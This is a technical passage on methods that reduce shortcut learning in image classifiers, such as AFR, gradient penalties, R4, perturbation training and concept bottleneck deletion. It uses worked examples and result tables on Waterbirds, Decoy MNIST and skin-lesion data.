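On the 95% version of Waterbirds, the best method in Yang's comparison used neither text nor an attribution map. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced, trains a standard network on 80% of the training pictures. It then retrains only the last layer on the other 20%, giving picture *i* the weight

$$
\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},
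$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, γ sets how strongly errors count, and $\beta_{y_i}$ compensates for unequal class sizes. Another term keeps the new layer close to the old one. With a γ of 4, a picture whose correct class got a probability of 0.1 counts about 30 times as much as one with 0.95. The network's errors fall mostly on birds with the wrong background, so these get the most weight. At a γ of 4.4, each of the four groups in Waterbirds had between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the training pictures.

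The table compares AFR and R4RR in per cent. The hit rate is the Pointing Game score.

| Method | 95% version, worst group | 95% version, hit rate | 100% version, worst group | 100% version, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 90.4 | 63.9 | 38.4 | 61.6 |
| R4RR | 87.1 | 76.6 | 84.8 | 74.7 |

AFR's lead of 3.3 points over R4RR on the 95% version is small given standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.7, but R4RR's much better maps clearly brought no advantage in accuracy there. AFR's worst-group accuracy differs by 52 points between the two versions, while its hit rate differs by only 2.3, so the two AFR networks would seem almost equally good if judged by hit rate.

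Part of R4RR's lead in hit rate may come from how Yang scored the maps. According to the thesis, Yang computed the scores from class activation maps, which R4RR trains directly. But the scores for the standard network and GALS match almost exactly those of Petryk and colleagues, who used RISE maps, so those two scores may not be comparable with the rest.

AFR fails on the 100% version because, like JTT, it needs training pictures that contradict the shortcut. R4RR's maps supply the missing information about the task, but they may be unnecessary when the training pictures are enough to correct the shortcut.

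### What the validation pictures give away

For Waterbirds, that information comes from the balanced validation set as well as the guidance maps, because Yang used per-group accuracy on it to choose λ, the starting epoch and the learning rates. In the 100% version, this set has 600 birds on the wrong background. This is two and a half times the number in the whole training set of the 95% version, which was enough for AFR to succeed.

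The classifier is not trained on these pictures, but using them to choose settings can still provide information about which feature is the shortcut. Suppose one network uses only the bird and another uses only the background. Both score 100% on validation pictures like the training pictures, so a developer has no reason to prefer either. On balanced pictures, the first still scores 100%, but the second scores 50%. Keeping the better network means choosing the one that uses the bird, without any instruction about birds. This effect may explain the 13-point difference between Petryk and colleagues' two standard networks.

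Researchers often choose a method's settings using validation data that is balanced or labelled for the shortcut. Petryk and colleagues chose λ for GALS on the balanced validation set of the 95% version and reused it on the 100% version. Qiu and colleagues tuned AFR on validation pictures labelled for the shortcut, and Yang selected AFR's settings by worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports choosing the final version of every method in its comparison this way, including methods that supposedly need no group labels. Delzer and Bender warn that such tuning exaggerates how robust a method would be in practice.

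Rao and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all birds on the wrong background from their Waterbirds validation set. Their best worst-group accuracy for an ordinary network, about 56%, is not directly comparable with R4RR's 84.8%, because R4RR used a different loss, had a map for every picture instead of 48 boxes, and had validation data that revealed the shortcut. The balanced validation set did little for networks without guidance. Rao and colleagues' standard network scored 39.6% on its worst group, and Yang's scored 40.3%. A balanced set may matter more for a guided network, because the developer also has to choose when and how strongly to apply the penalty.

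R4RR's other results depend less on this help. The validation pictures for Red Meat came from the same uncleaned collection as the training pictures. For Decoy MNIST, Yang reused the λ from the 100% version of Waterbirds and scaled the starting epoch to the shorter training run, because validation pictures with the grey patches could favour settings that let the model rely on them. Worst-group accuracy still reached 95.8%, so at least one set of values worked on a very different task without any patch-free pictures to tune on, although those values came from tuning on balanced pictures of birds.

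"Learning to Look" used a criterion that could work even if every validation picture contained the shortcut. Yang and colleagues ranked settings by

$$
\text{validation accuracy}\times(1-L_{\text{align}}),
$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the divergence between the classifier's map and the guidance map. When two networks are equally accurate, this favours the one whose map fits the text better. The information then comes from the instruction instead of from specially balanced pictures. But the criterion selects for plausibility, so it would also favour a network that had learned to produce the right map while still using the background.

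## When a small gradient does not mean independence

In the logistic model of the 2017 penalty, a zero gradient forced the shortcut's weight to zero. But a network with just two hidden units can base every answer on the background even when its gradient with respect to the background is zero on every training picture.

### A step between two flat places

Let $x_1$ be 1 for a waterbird's shape and 0 for a landbird's, and let $x_2$ be 1 for water and 0 for land. As in the 100% version of Waterbirds, every training picture has both values at 1 or both at 0. A small network computes the score for "waterbird" as

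$$
z = 10\max(0,\;2x_2-0.5)-10\max(0,\;2x_2-1.5)-5.
$$

| Background | $x_2$ | Score | Probability of "waterbird" | Gradient for the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0 | −5 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 20 |
| Water | 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 0 |

The score rises by 10 logits (units of log-odds) as the background changes from land to water. The whole rise happens between background values of 0.25 and 0.75, where there are no training pictures, so the penalty is zero on every training picture for any λ. The cross-entropy is also low, at 0.007 per picture. But the score does not depend on the bird's shape, so the network would misclassify every bird on the wrong background.

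The rule $z=10x_1-5$ uses only shape and gives the same two losses, so only the weight decay term differs between the rules. A hidden unit that contributes a slope of *s* adds at least 2*s* to the sum of squared weights. The step needs two units with a slope of 20 each, which together add at least 80, while the shape rule needs one unit with a slope of 10, which adds 20.

Penalising curvature as well as slope would not help here, because the step is flat around both training values and so has neither slope nor curvature there. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) describes a training method that implicitly penalises both along shortcut dimensions, but its curvature term vanishes wherever the model is locally linear.

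*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares the gradient penalty with projection, which deletes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal representation. Even with a very large λ, the gradient penalty leaves the component along that direction in place and only makes the readout, the part that turns the representation into an answer, insensitive to it. With a linear readout, the two methods lead to the same training dynamics. But a readout with a step in it can be insensitive to the component at the training pictures and still use it elsewhere.

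### Why the penalty needs a smooth network

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, by Heo, Piratla and colleagues, analyses this problem for a regression task with two inputs, the second of which is the shortcut. It assumes that the fitted function comes from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) with a squared-exponential kernel. The kernel has a length scale for each input, which is roughly how far that input must move before the function can change much. The inverse square of each length scale has a Gamma prior with mean α/β, so a small α/β favours smooth functions.

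Theorem 1 concerns a function fitted to the training labels and to the extra condition that its derivative with respect to the shortcut is zero at every training point. If the shortcut then moves by δ, the theorem gives

$$
f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\right).
$$

Θ gives the order of growth and omits constants that depend on the labels. The theorem therefore describes how the change scales but does not guarantee a minimum change. For example, if all the labels were zero, the fitted function would be flat. The proof also assumes that δ is small compared with the distance to the training points. In practice, zero gradients at the training points protect the rest of the input space only if α/β is small. Smoothing the function along the shortcut alone would be enough, but Heo and colleagues point out that a neural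 network has no separate smoothness setting for each feature, only overall controls such as weight decay.

Proposition 2 extends the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, like the one in the example. If $w$ contains the weights into the hidden units and $v$ the weights out of them, changing the masked inputs by Δ changes the output by at most

$$
\tfrac12\big(\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert w\rVert^2\big)\lVert\Delta\rVert.
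$$

The proposition presents this as the exact order of growth, but the proof supports only an upper limit. When the step has its smallest possible weights, the limit is 40 and the actual jump is 10. The same limit holds for a network trained without a gradient penalty, so only smaller weights can lower it.

Smoothing also makes the network less sensitive to useful features. On the version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half the picture, the typical gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 after training with the penalty. This was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half, so the network had become nearly insensitive to the digit too. On photographs from six ImageNet classes with marked backgrounds, the penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%.

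### What smoothing does to correlated features

Weight decay also cannot identify which of two correlated features is the shortcut. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) study this problem in a linear model with three kinds of input: known concepts *C*, relevant but unidentified concepts *U*, and shortcuts *S*. They assume that *C* and *U* together include every cause of the output, and that the output is a weighted sum of *C* and *U* plus noise. Their penalties apply to the model's weights instead of an attribution map, but in a linear model a feature's weight is also its gradient.

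Their first proposition is that an L1 penalty does not guarantee a smaller weight on the shortcut. If *U* and *S* are identical, a total weight of 2 incurs the same L1 penalty however the model divides it between them, so the model can put all of it on the shortcut. EYE, a mixed penalty that favours known concepts, does not guarantee a smaller weight either. According to the same proposition, L2 penalties, such as weight decay, never increase the shortcut's weight.

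This second claim is too strong. The proof shows that the penalised weights shrink as a group, but an individual weight can still grow. Suppose the output equals *U*, *S* has a correlation of 0.9 with *U*, and both have unit variance. Without a penalty, the best fit gives *U* a weight of 1 and *S* a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes these weights to 0.725 and 0.225. The smoothing that a gradient penalty requires could therefore increase reliance on a shortcut that the text and mask leave out.

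The second proposition gives conditions for removing the shortcut completely. It assumes one feature of each kind, with $S=\delta_cC+\delta_uU$, where *C* and *U* are not collinear. The true weights $\beta_c$ and $\beta_u$ are not negative, and the penalty is weak enough not to worsen the fit. Under L1, the condition is

$$
\frac{\delta_c+\delta_u-1}{\delta_c}\le 0,
$$

so if $\delta_c$ is positive, the two coefficients can add up to at most 1. EYE has a longer condition on the same quantities. For an L2 penalty that gives the three features the strengths $\lambda_c$, $\lambda_u$ and $\lambda_s$, the algebra in the proof leaves the shortcut with the weight

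$$
\hat\beta_s=\frac{\lambda_c\beta_c\delta_c+\lambda_u\beta_u\delta_u}{\lambda_c\delta_c^2+\lambda_u\delta_u^2+\lambda_s}.
$$

The separate condition printed for plain L2 does not match this general result. With true weights of 1 and both δ values at 0.4, L1 removes the shortcut, but L2 with equal strengths leaves it with a weight of 0.61. Raising $\lambda_s$ to 1,000 reduces that weight to less than 0.001.

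Hong and colleagues recommend scaling every feature to unit variance because, they say, $\delta_c+\delta_u$ then equals 1. When *C* and *U* are uncorrelated, however, $\delta_c^2+\delta_u^2$ equals 1, so if both coefficients are positive, their sum is greater than 1 and L1 favours the shortcut.

In their synthetic experiments with a linear model, every penalty worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. When it was correlated with unknown concepts, only a penalty with a much larger $\lambda_s$ worked, and they had set that value by hand because they knew which feature was the shortcut. A mask or a sentence supplies the same kind of knowledge. In a small neural network, the ordinary penalties failed even in the easier case.

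### Training on the worst change to the masked region

Heo and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers on altered pictures instead of gradients at the original ones. For each training picture $x$ with label $y$ and mask $m$ of irrelevant pixels, the loss is

$$
\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+a\max_{|\epsilon_i|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big).
$$

The second term, weighted by *a*, is the classification loss after the most harmful change that alters no masked pixel by more than κ. If κ is 1 in the two-feature example, the change can turn a waterbird's background into land. The network then predicts "landbird" with high confidence, and the loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007. If κ is 0.2, the score stays flat and the loss does not change.

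Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so the paper tests three approximations. Avg-Ex averages the loss over random noise, and PGD-Ex searches for a harmful change in seven gradient steps. IBP-Ex calculates limits that cover every permitted change by passing a range of values for each pixel through the network. This works poorly for large networks because the ranges become too wide.

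Theorem 2 uses the same Gaussian process as before. It limits the effect of moving the shortcut:

$$
\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}.
$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the greatest distance along the shortcut from any input to its nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the function's largest value. The coverage gap *C* is the greatest distance along the shortcut from any input to the nearest input with a low loss. Smoothness still matters, but better training against perturbations can reduce *C* without making the function less responsive to useful features.

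The advantage weakens when there are many irrelevant features. Proposition 1 considers linear regression with *D* irrelevant inputs that all equal the label *y*, and one relevant input that equals *y* plus noise with variance 1/*K*. Avg-Ex adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant input, and the fitted weights are

$$
w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ for each},\qquad w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K}.
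$$

With *K* at 10, the relevant input gets a weight of 0.91 when there is one irrelevant input, but only 0.025 when there are 390. The model can average the irrelevant inputs, which cancels most of the noise and recovers the label. Noise that shifted all the irrelevant inputs together would not cancel, and the relevant input would keep its weight of 0.91. This is a reason to replace a whole background at once instead of adding noise to its pixels.

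In linear regression with squared error, adding this noise has exactly the same effect on average as adding the squared weights of the masked inputs to the loss, which is the gradient penalty with a λ of 1. Both methods need a strength that grows with the number of irrelevant inputs, so the proposition does not show that a gradient penalty handles many features better.

Combining the two approaches worked best. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The plant task is to recognise diseased leaves, and the shortcut is the nutrient solution behind them.

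| Method | Decoy MNIST, half-picture decoy | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Combining the methods nearly solved the decoy task, where neither method exceeded 52% alone. IBP-Ex alone kept the network responsive to the digit but left a typical gradient of 6.7 on the decoy half, which the gradient penalty could then reduce. On skin lesions, the gains from combining the methods were within the variation between runs.

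Heo and colleagues also measured reliance directly by painting over the coloured patches in images of benign lesions. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP-Ex, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty together. The results varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, but the averages suggest that even the best of these networks still used the patches.

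### R4 and the steepest slope in a neighbourhood

R4, short for Robustly Right for the Right Reasons, keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to a neighbourhood of each picture. Ghitu and colleagues replace the gradient at the training picture with the largest masked gradient within a radius ε:

$$
L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert.
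$$

This leads to a limit on reliance. Call the largest masked gradient δ\*, and move from $x$ to $x+m\odot\xi$ in a straight line. The total change in the output is the sum of the small changes along the way:

$$
f(x+m\odot\xi)-f(x)=\int_0^1 \big(m\odot\nabla f(x+t\,m\odot\xi)\big)\cdot\xi\;dt .
$$

The masked gradient never exceeds δ\* on this line, so the output changes by at most $\delta^*\lVert\xi\rVert\le\delta^*\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser bound, $\delta^*\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$. Their proof infers a bound on curvature from the bound on the gradient, which is not valid in general, but their bound on the output change is still correct because the tighter one holds.

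The table applies R4 to the two-feature network, starting from land. By symmetry, the results are the same starting from water.

| Radius ε | Largest gradient δ\* | Actual change in score within the radius | Limit δ\*ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

R4 penalises this network once the radius exceeds 0.25. With a radius of 0.3, training could remove the penalty by confining the rise to the interval between 0.35 and 0.65. The slope there would be 33, and the total rise would still be 10. Ruling out every such step requires a radius of 1. The training set has no landbird on water and no waterbird on land, so each neighbourhood must reach the opposite background by itself. A penalty of zero then guarantees that swapping the background does not change the network's output.

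The same reasoning gives a radius for Decoy MNIST. The patches range in brightness from 30 to 255, so the neighbourhood must let each pixel change by 88% of the full brightness range.

Computing the maximum exactly is intractable for neural networks, so there are three versions of R4:

- **Rand-R4** samples random changes to the masked region and keeps the largest value it finds.
- **Adv-R4** searches for the largest value by taking gradient steps, and can still miss it.
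- **Cert-R4** passes ranges of values forwards and backwards through the network to calculate an upper limit, which is usually too high but covers every change within the radius.

Unlike the objective above, the formulas for these versions measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, not how large it is. A linear classifier with a weight of 5 on the shortcut has the same gradient everywhere, so it would get no penalty. Adding the 2017 penalty at the training picture would fix this, because the gradient elsewhere in the neighbourhood can't exceed the gradient at that picture plus the change.

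The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives relative core sensitivity on Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs with marked backgrounds. This score, at most 100, is higher when noise in the background does less harm than noise on the object. Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to images of skin lesions, and Decoy IMDB adds a telltale name to each film review.

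| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | Skin lesions | Plants | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 51.6 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 | – |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 68.5 |
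| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 | – |

Cert-R4 did best on plants and on both image sets with planted patches. On skin lesions, Rand-R4 beat Cert-R4 by less than Cert-R4's results varied between runs. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of a picture reached only 85.3% on Decoy MNIST, so the maximum seems to matter more than a less noisy map.

On Decoy DERM, Cert-R4 made the network much less sensitive to the masked region than to the rest of the picture. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how far the gradients could vary under small changes to the picture, and the average was 1.3 in the masked region and 454 elsewhere. With the 2017 penalty, both averages were about 5,800. On skin lesions, Cert-R4's averages were 0.90 and 1.07, so its gain there is harder to attribute to ignoring the patches. Cert-R4 is also sensitive to network design, and its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers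 changed the number of layers.

### Good masks and many masks

Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks or removed some of them. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 kept its accuracy as long as some pictures had masks. Enlarging the masks lowered accuracy the most because the larger masks also covered useful features. Shifting or misplacing them also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, while shrinking them had little effect. Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to put the quality of masks ahead of their number.

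For text-guided training, this means that segmentation errors are most harmful when they enlarge the mask of irrelevant pixels, as when the segmentation misses a bird's beak. Including a little water in the bird's outline shrinks the mask, which is less harmful.

The comparison between different numbers of masks partly reflects weight decay. When Ghitu and colleagues first removed masks and left everything else the same, the accuracy of the methods that used weight decay barely changed. They suspected that weight decay was responsible for much of the accuracy credited to the masks, so in the main comparison they scaled it by the share of masks that remained. The older methods then did much worse as masks were removed, but their weight decay was also being reduced. Cert-R4's result on Decoy MNIST is clearer because the method used no weight decay and failed only when there were no masks.

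### Replacing the region in the training pictures

A simpler alternative is to edit the background, keep the label and train on the new picture as well. In the two-feature example, moving a single waterbird onto land gives a cross-entropy of 5.007, which reveals the step without computing a gradient or choosing a radius. This method controls the output only for the backgrounds used in the edits, but those can differ from the original as much as necessary.

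Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, let the classifier's own behaviour determine what to edit. Their method, SS-CA, uses no text and no human masks. For each selected training picture, it works as follows:

1. Pick a competing class from those the classifier scores highly, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose.
2. Divide the picture into regions and add them to a set one at a time, each time choosing the region that does most to make removing the set favour the competing class.
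3. Fill these regions with a mixture of a low-frequency version of the picture, a blurred version and its mean colour.
4. Keep the edited picture only if the classifier's margin for the correct class has fallen but its answer is still correct.
5. Train on the original and the edited picture with the same label.

A linear classifier on a frozen CLIP encoder improved from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on the artworks and cartoons of ImageNet-R. With a ResNet-101, ImageNet accuracy was unchanged and ImageNet-R accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Most of CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R came from the mixed filling, since choosing regions this way without it reached only 34.8%. No run used the same filling in random regions, so it is unclear how much the choice of region matters.

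SS-CA is meant to make a classifier use more of the available evidence, such as a swan's neck and wings as well as its head, but it has no information about which evidence is legitimate. If the classifier relies on the bird, SS-CA may blur the bird and keep the label, which encourages the classifier to use the water. If the classifier relies entirely on the water, removing the water changes its answer, so the fourth step discards the edited picture. Chen and colleagues did not test SS-CA on a dataset with a known shortcut. A mask from the phrase "a photo of a bird" would supply the missing information by restricting the edits to the background.

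Editing can also create pictures unlike any the classifier will be used on. Chen and colleagues warn that black masks, random noise and backgrounds from other pictures can distort a picture's meaning, so they use milder fillings. But a mild filling may leave the shortcut in place, since a blurred lake is still blue. Harsher fillings can introduce a new shortcut. For example, if only benign lesions have coloured patches and someone paints grey rectangles over the patches, the rectangles become a sign of a benign lesion.

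The result looks more natural the more separate the region is from the object. Painting over a letter in the black corner of a radiograph leaves an ordinary radiograph. Removing the water around a swimming duck leaves half a duck in mid-air, and removing the sauce from ribs requires inventing the meat underneath. R4's neighbourhoods also include unnatural pictures, such as those with backgrounds halfway between forest and lake, but R4 only requires the output to change slowly there, so these pictures don't need correct labels.

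## Deleting a named concept from a concept bottleneck model

Masks, penalties and edited pictures can only push a network away from the water behind a bird. A *concept bottleneck model* seems to offer something more direct, a number labelled "water in background" that anyone can remove from the calculation. The model first scores a picture on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer:

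$$
z=b+\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x).
$$

Here $s_i(x)$ is the score of picture $x$ for concept *i*, $w_i$ is that concept's weight, $b$ is a constant and $z$ is the score for the class. The weights serve as the explanation. The model uses them to compute its answer, so they describe this last step accurately, which an attribution map might not. But they don't guarantee that a score depends only on the concept it is named after.

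### Writing the list and scoring it

The first models of this kind needed people to mark which concepts appear in every training picture. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by adding the concepts to a finished network. The network turns a picture into a vector $f(x)$, and each concept has a vector $c_i$ of its own. The score measures how far the picture's vector extends in the concept's direction:

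$$
s_i(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}.
$$

A concept's vector can come from 50 pairs of example pictures, with and without the concept, or from CLIP's text encoder, which needs only a phrase. The researchers took the phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers". On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the bottleneck built from these phrases reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for a classifier that used the whole image vector.

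Language models soon took over the job of writing the concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen and colleagues ask GPT-3 for the features of each class. CLIP scores the training pictures against every phrase, and a new layer on top of an existing network learns to reproduce these scores. A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, then predicts the class. LaBo, also from 2023, selects from GPT-3's phrases and uses CLIP's scores directly. According to *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), LaBo uses 50 concepts per class by default, which comes to 10,000 for the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset.

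Like Elisha and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues warn that such lists may be incomplete in specialised fields. The lists can also include shortcuts. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked a language model what a mountain bike looks like. Its answers included trees and a road as well as wheels and a handle.

### A deletion in numbers

Suppose a model scores three concepts between 0 and 1: webbed feet, flat bill and water in background. Their weights for "waterbird" are 2, 1 and 3, the constant is −3, and the probability of "waterbird" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a landbird on a lake with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9,

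$$
z=2(0.1)+1(0.2)+3(0.9)-3=0.1,
$$

so the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 52% and gets the bird wrong. Setting the weight of the water concept to zero lowers $z$ to −2.6 and the probability to 7%. The table shows the probability of "waterbird" for this picture and three others.

| Picture | Scores (feet, bill, water) | Before | Water deleted | Deleted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
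| Waterbird on a lake | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 91% | 40% | 90% |
| Waterbird in a forest | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 48% | 40% | 90% |
| Landbird on a lake | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 52% | 7% | 10% |
| Landbird in a forest | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 9% | 7% | 10% |

The deletion corrects the answer for the landbird on the lake, but the model now calls both waterbirds landbirds. The constant of −3 suited a model in which water could add as many as 3 points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compensate by rescaling the remaining weights so that their sizes add up to the old total. In this example the total has fallen from 6 to 3, so both remaining weights double, which makes all four answers right.

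Another option is to retrain the last layer without the deleted score. Retraining can adjust the constant and use concepts that the old layer neglected. But it uses the same biased pictures, so any remaining score that reveals the background will look useful.

### The first editing experiments

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested deletion on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by the other objects that appear in them. In one of ten tasks, every training picture of a table also showed a dog, but no test picture of a table did. The researchers set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" only. Across the ten tasks, such deletions raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and rescaling raised it further to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on pictures like the test pictures gave 85.9%.

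Most of the gain came from rescaling. Every edit that rescaled the weights also deleted a concept, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on deleting the right concept.

A study with 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers tested how well people choose which concepts to delete. In each of nine tasks, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to delete, without knowing the shortcut or seeing the model's accuracy. They deleted between three and four concepts per task on average and took about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Choosing each deletion by its effect on test accuracy, which indicates how much deletion could achieve, gave 74.0%.

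In these tasks, the shortcut object was missing from the affected class's test pictures. Waterbirds is a harder test because a landbird can appear on the background that the model associates with waterbirds.

### Retraining can bring back a synonym

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, used Waterbirds to compare deletion with and without retraining. Six users marked unwanted concepts in a post-hoc bottleneck built on CLIP and in PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches that users identify by looking at examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

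| Treatment | CLIP bottleneck | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 71.9 |
| Concepts deleted | 13.9 | 74.4 |
| Deleted, then retrained | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Retrained on reweighted pictures | 55.6 | 74.2 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 79.4 |

Deletion alone nearly halved the CLIP bottleneck's worst-group accuracy. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this model, which had only 10 to 30 concepts, had relied on the background rather than useful bird features. Deletion did less harm to PIP-Net, which had 100 to 200 concepts.

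Ordinary retraining helped the CLIP bottleneck, but the new layer used other background concepts. In one example, "harbor" and "lake" had been among the strongest concepts for waterbirds, and "water" became one after retraining. For landbirds, "bamboo" appeared after "forest" and "tree" were gone. A user who wants to delete a shortcut therefore has to search the whole concept list for synonyms, including concepts whose current weight is zero.

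CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, uses the deleted scores to change the training data. It records how strongly each picture shows the unwanted concepts and pairs these scores with the picture's class. A small classifier then learns to distinguish the real pairs from pairs with shuffled classes. If it gives a pair the probability η of being shuffled, the picture gets the weight

$$
u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.
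$$

A picture of a waterbird on grass is unusual in the real data, so it might get an η of 0.8 and count four times, while one of a waterbird on a beach with an η of 0.2 would count as a quarter of a picture. Before it retrains the model, CBDebug also blends unwanted concepts into low-weight pictures, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

On the CLIP bottleneck, reweighting alone did about as well as the full method, given that both varied by about 15 points between runs. Using the "beach" score to find informative pictures evidently helped more than deleting it. But the 100% version of Waterbirds has no counterexamples for reweighting or AFR to use. Blending in unwanted concepts could create some, but blending alone left the CLIP bottleneck at 25.9%.

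Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model mark the unwanted concepts. Deletion alone then reduced the CLIP bottleneck's worst-group accuracy to 2.5%, while CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. A language model can apparently replace the user, but what one does after deletion matters much more.

### Water in the score for webbed feet

A user can find synonyms by reading the list, but is less likely to notice that the score for "webbed feet" itself responds to water. Researchers call it *leakage* when a concept score carries information that the true presence or absence of the concept does not. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that recognises men partly through a score named "young", which has come to encode the name of a basketball team.

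In the three-concept example, suppose the score for webbed feet is 0.3 higher on a lake than in a forest. After the deletion and rescaling, its weight is 4, so replacing the lake with a forest still lowers $z$ by 1.2. Retraining could make this worse. The last column of the table shows what the layer would compute with weights of 6 and −5.

| Picture | Webbed feet | Flat bill | 6 × feet − 5 × bill |
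|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on a lake | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Waterbird in a forest | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Landbird on a lake | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Landbird in a forest | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The bird's contributions cancel out, so this model would classify by water alone, even though both concepts name parts of a bird. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, its predictions would still match every training label.

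*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) showed that leakage can occur even when the concept scores are learned without any information about the final task. The researchers trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits other than 4 and 5 to estimate whether each digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second network used these two estimates to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer to both concept questions was always no, so the second network's accuracy should have been no better than 50%, but it was 69%. The estimate for "4" depends on how far a picture lies from the first network's boundary around 4s, and this distance gives some indication of which other digit the picture shows.

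Another of their experiments resembles deletion followed by retraining of the whole model. The label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A network that received the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. The bottleneck model, which learned its concept scores and its final prediction together, reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, so training had put information about that concept into the scores named for the other two.

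*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how concept scores can leak information about the class. A network might score "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat, and the reverse for a dog. Both animals have fur and a tail, but the last layer can tell them apart by comparing the two scores. In an extreme case on the CUB bird dataset, a model identified the right species for 82.1% of the pictures but got the full set of concepts right for only 0.1%.

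Their remedy starts from *hard* concepts, where the last layer receives a yes or no for each concept instead of a probability. A standard hard model classified the species correctly for 79.5% of the pictures and got all the concepts right for 68.0%. Letting each concept prediction also depend on the previous ones raised these figures to 81.7% and 81.4%.

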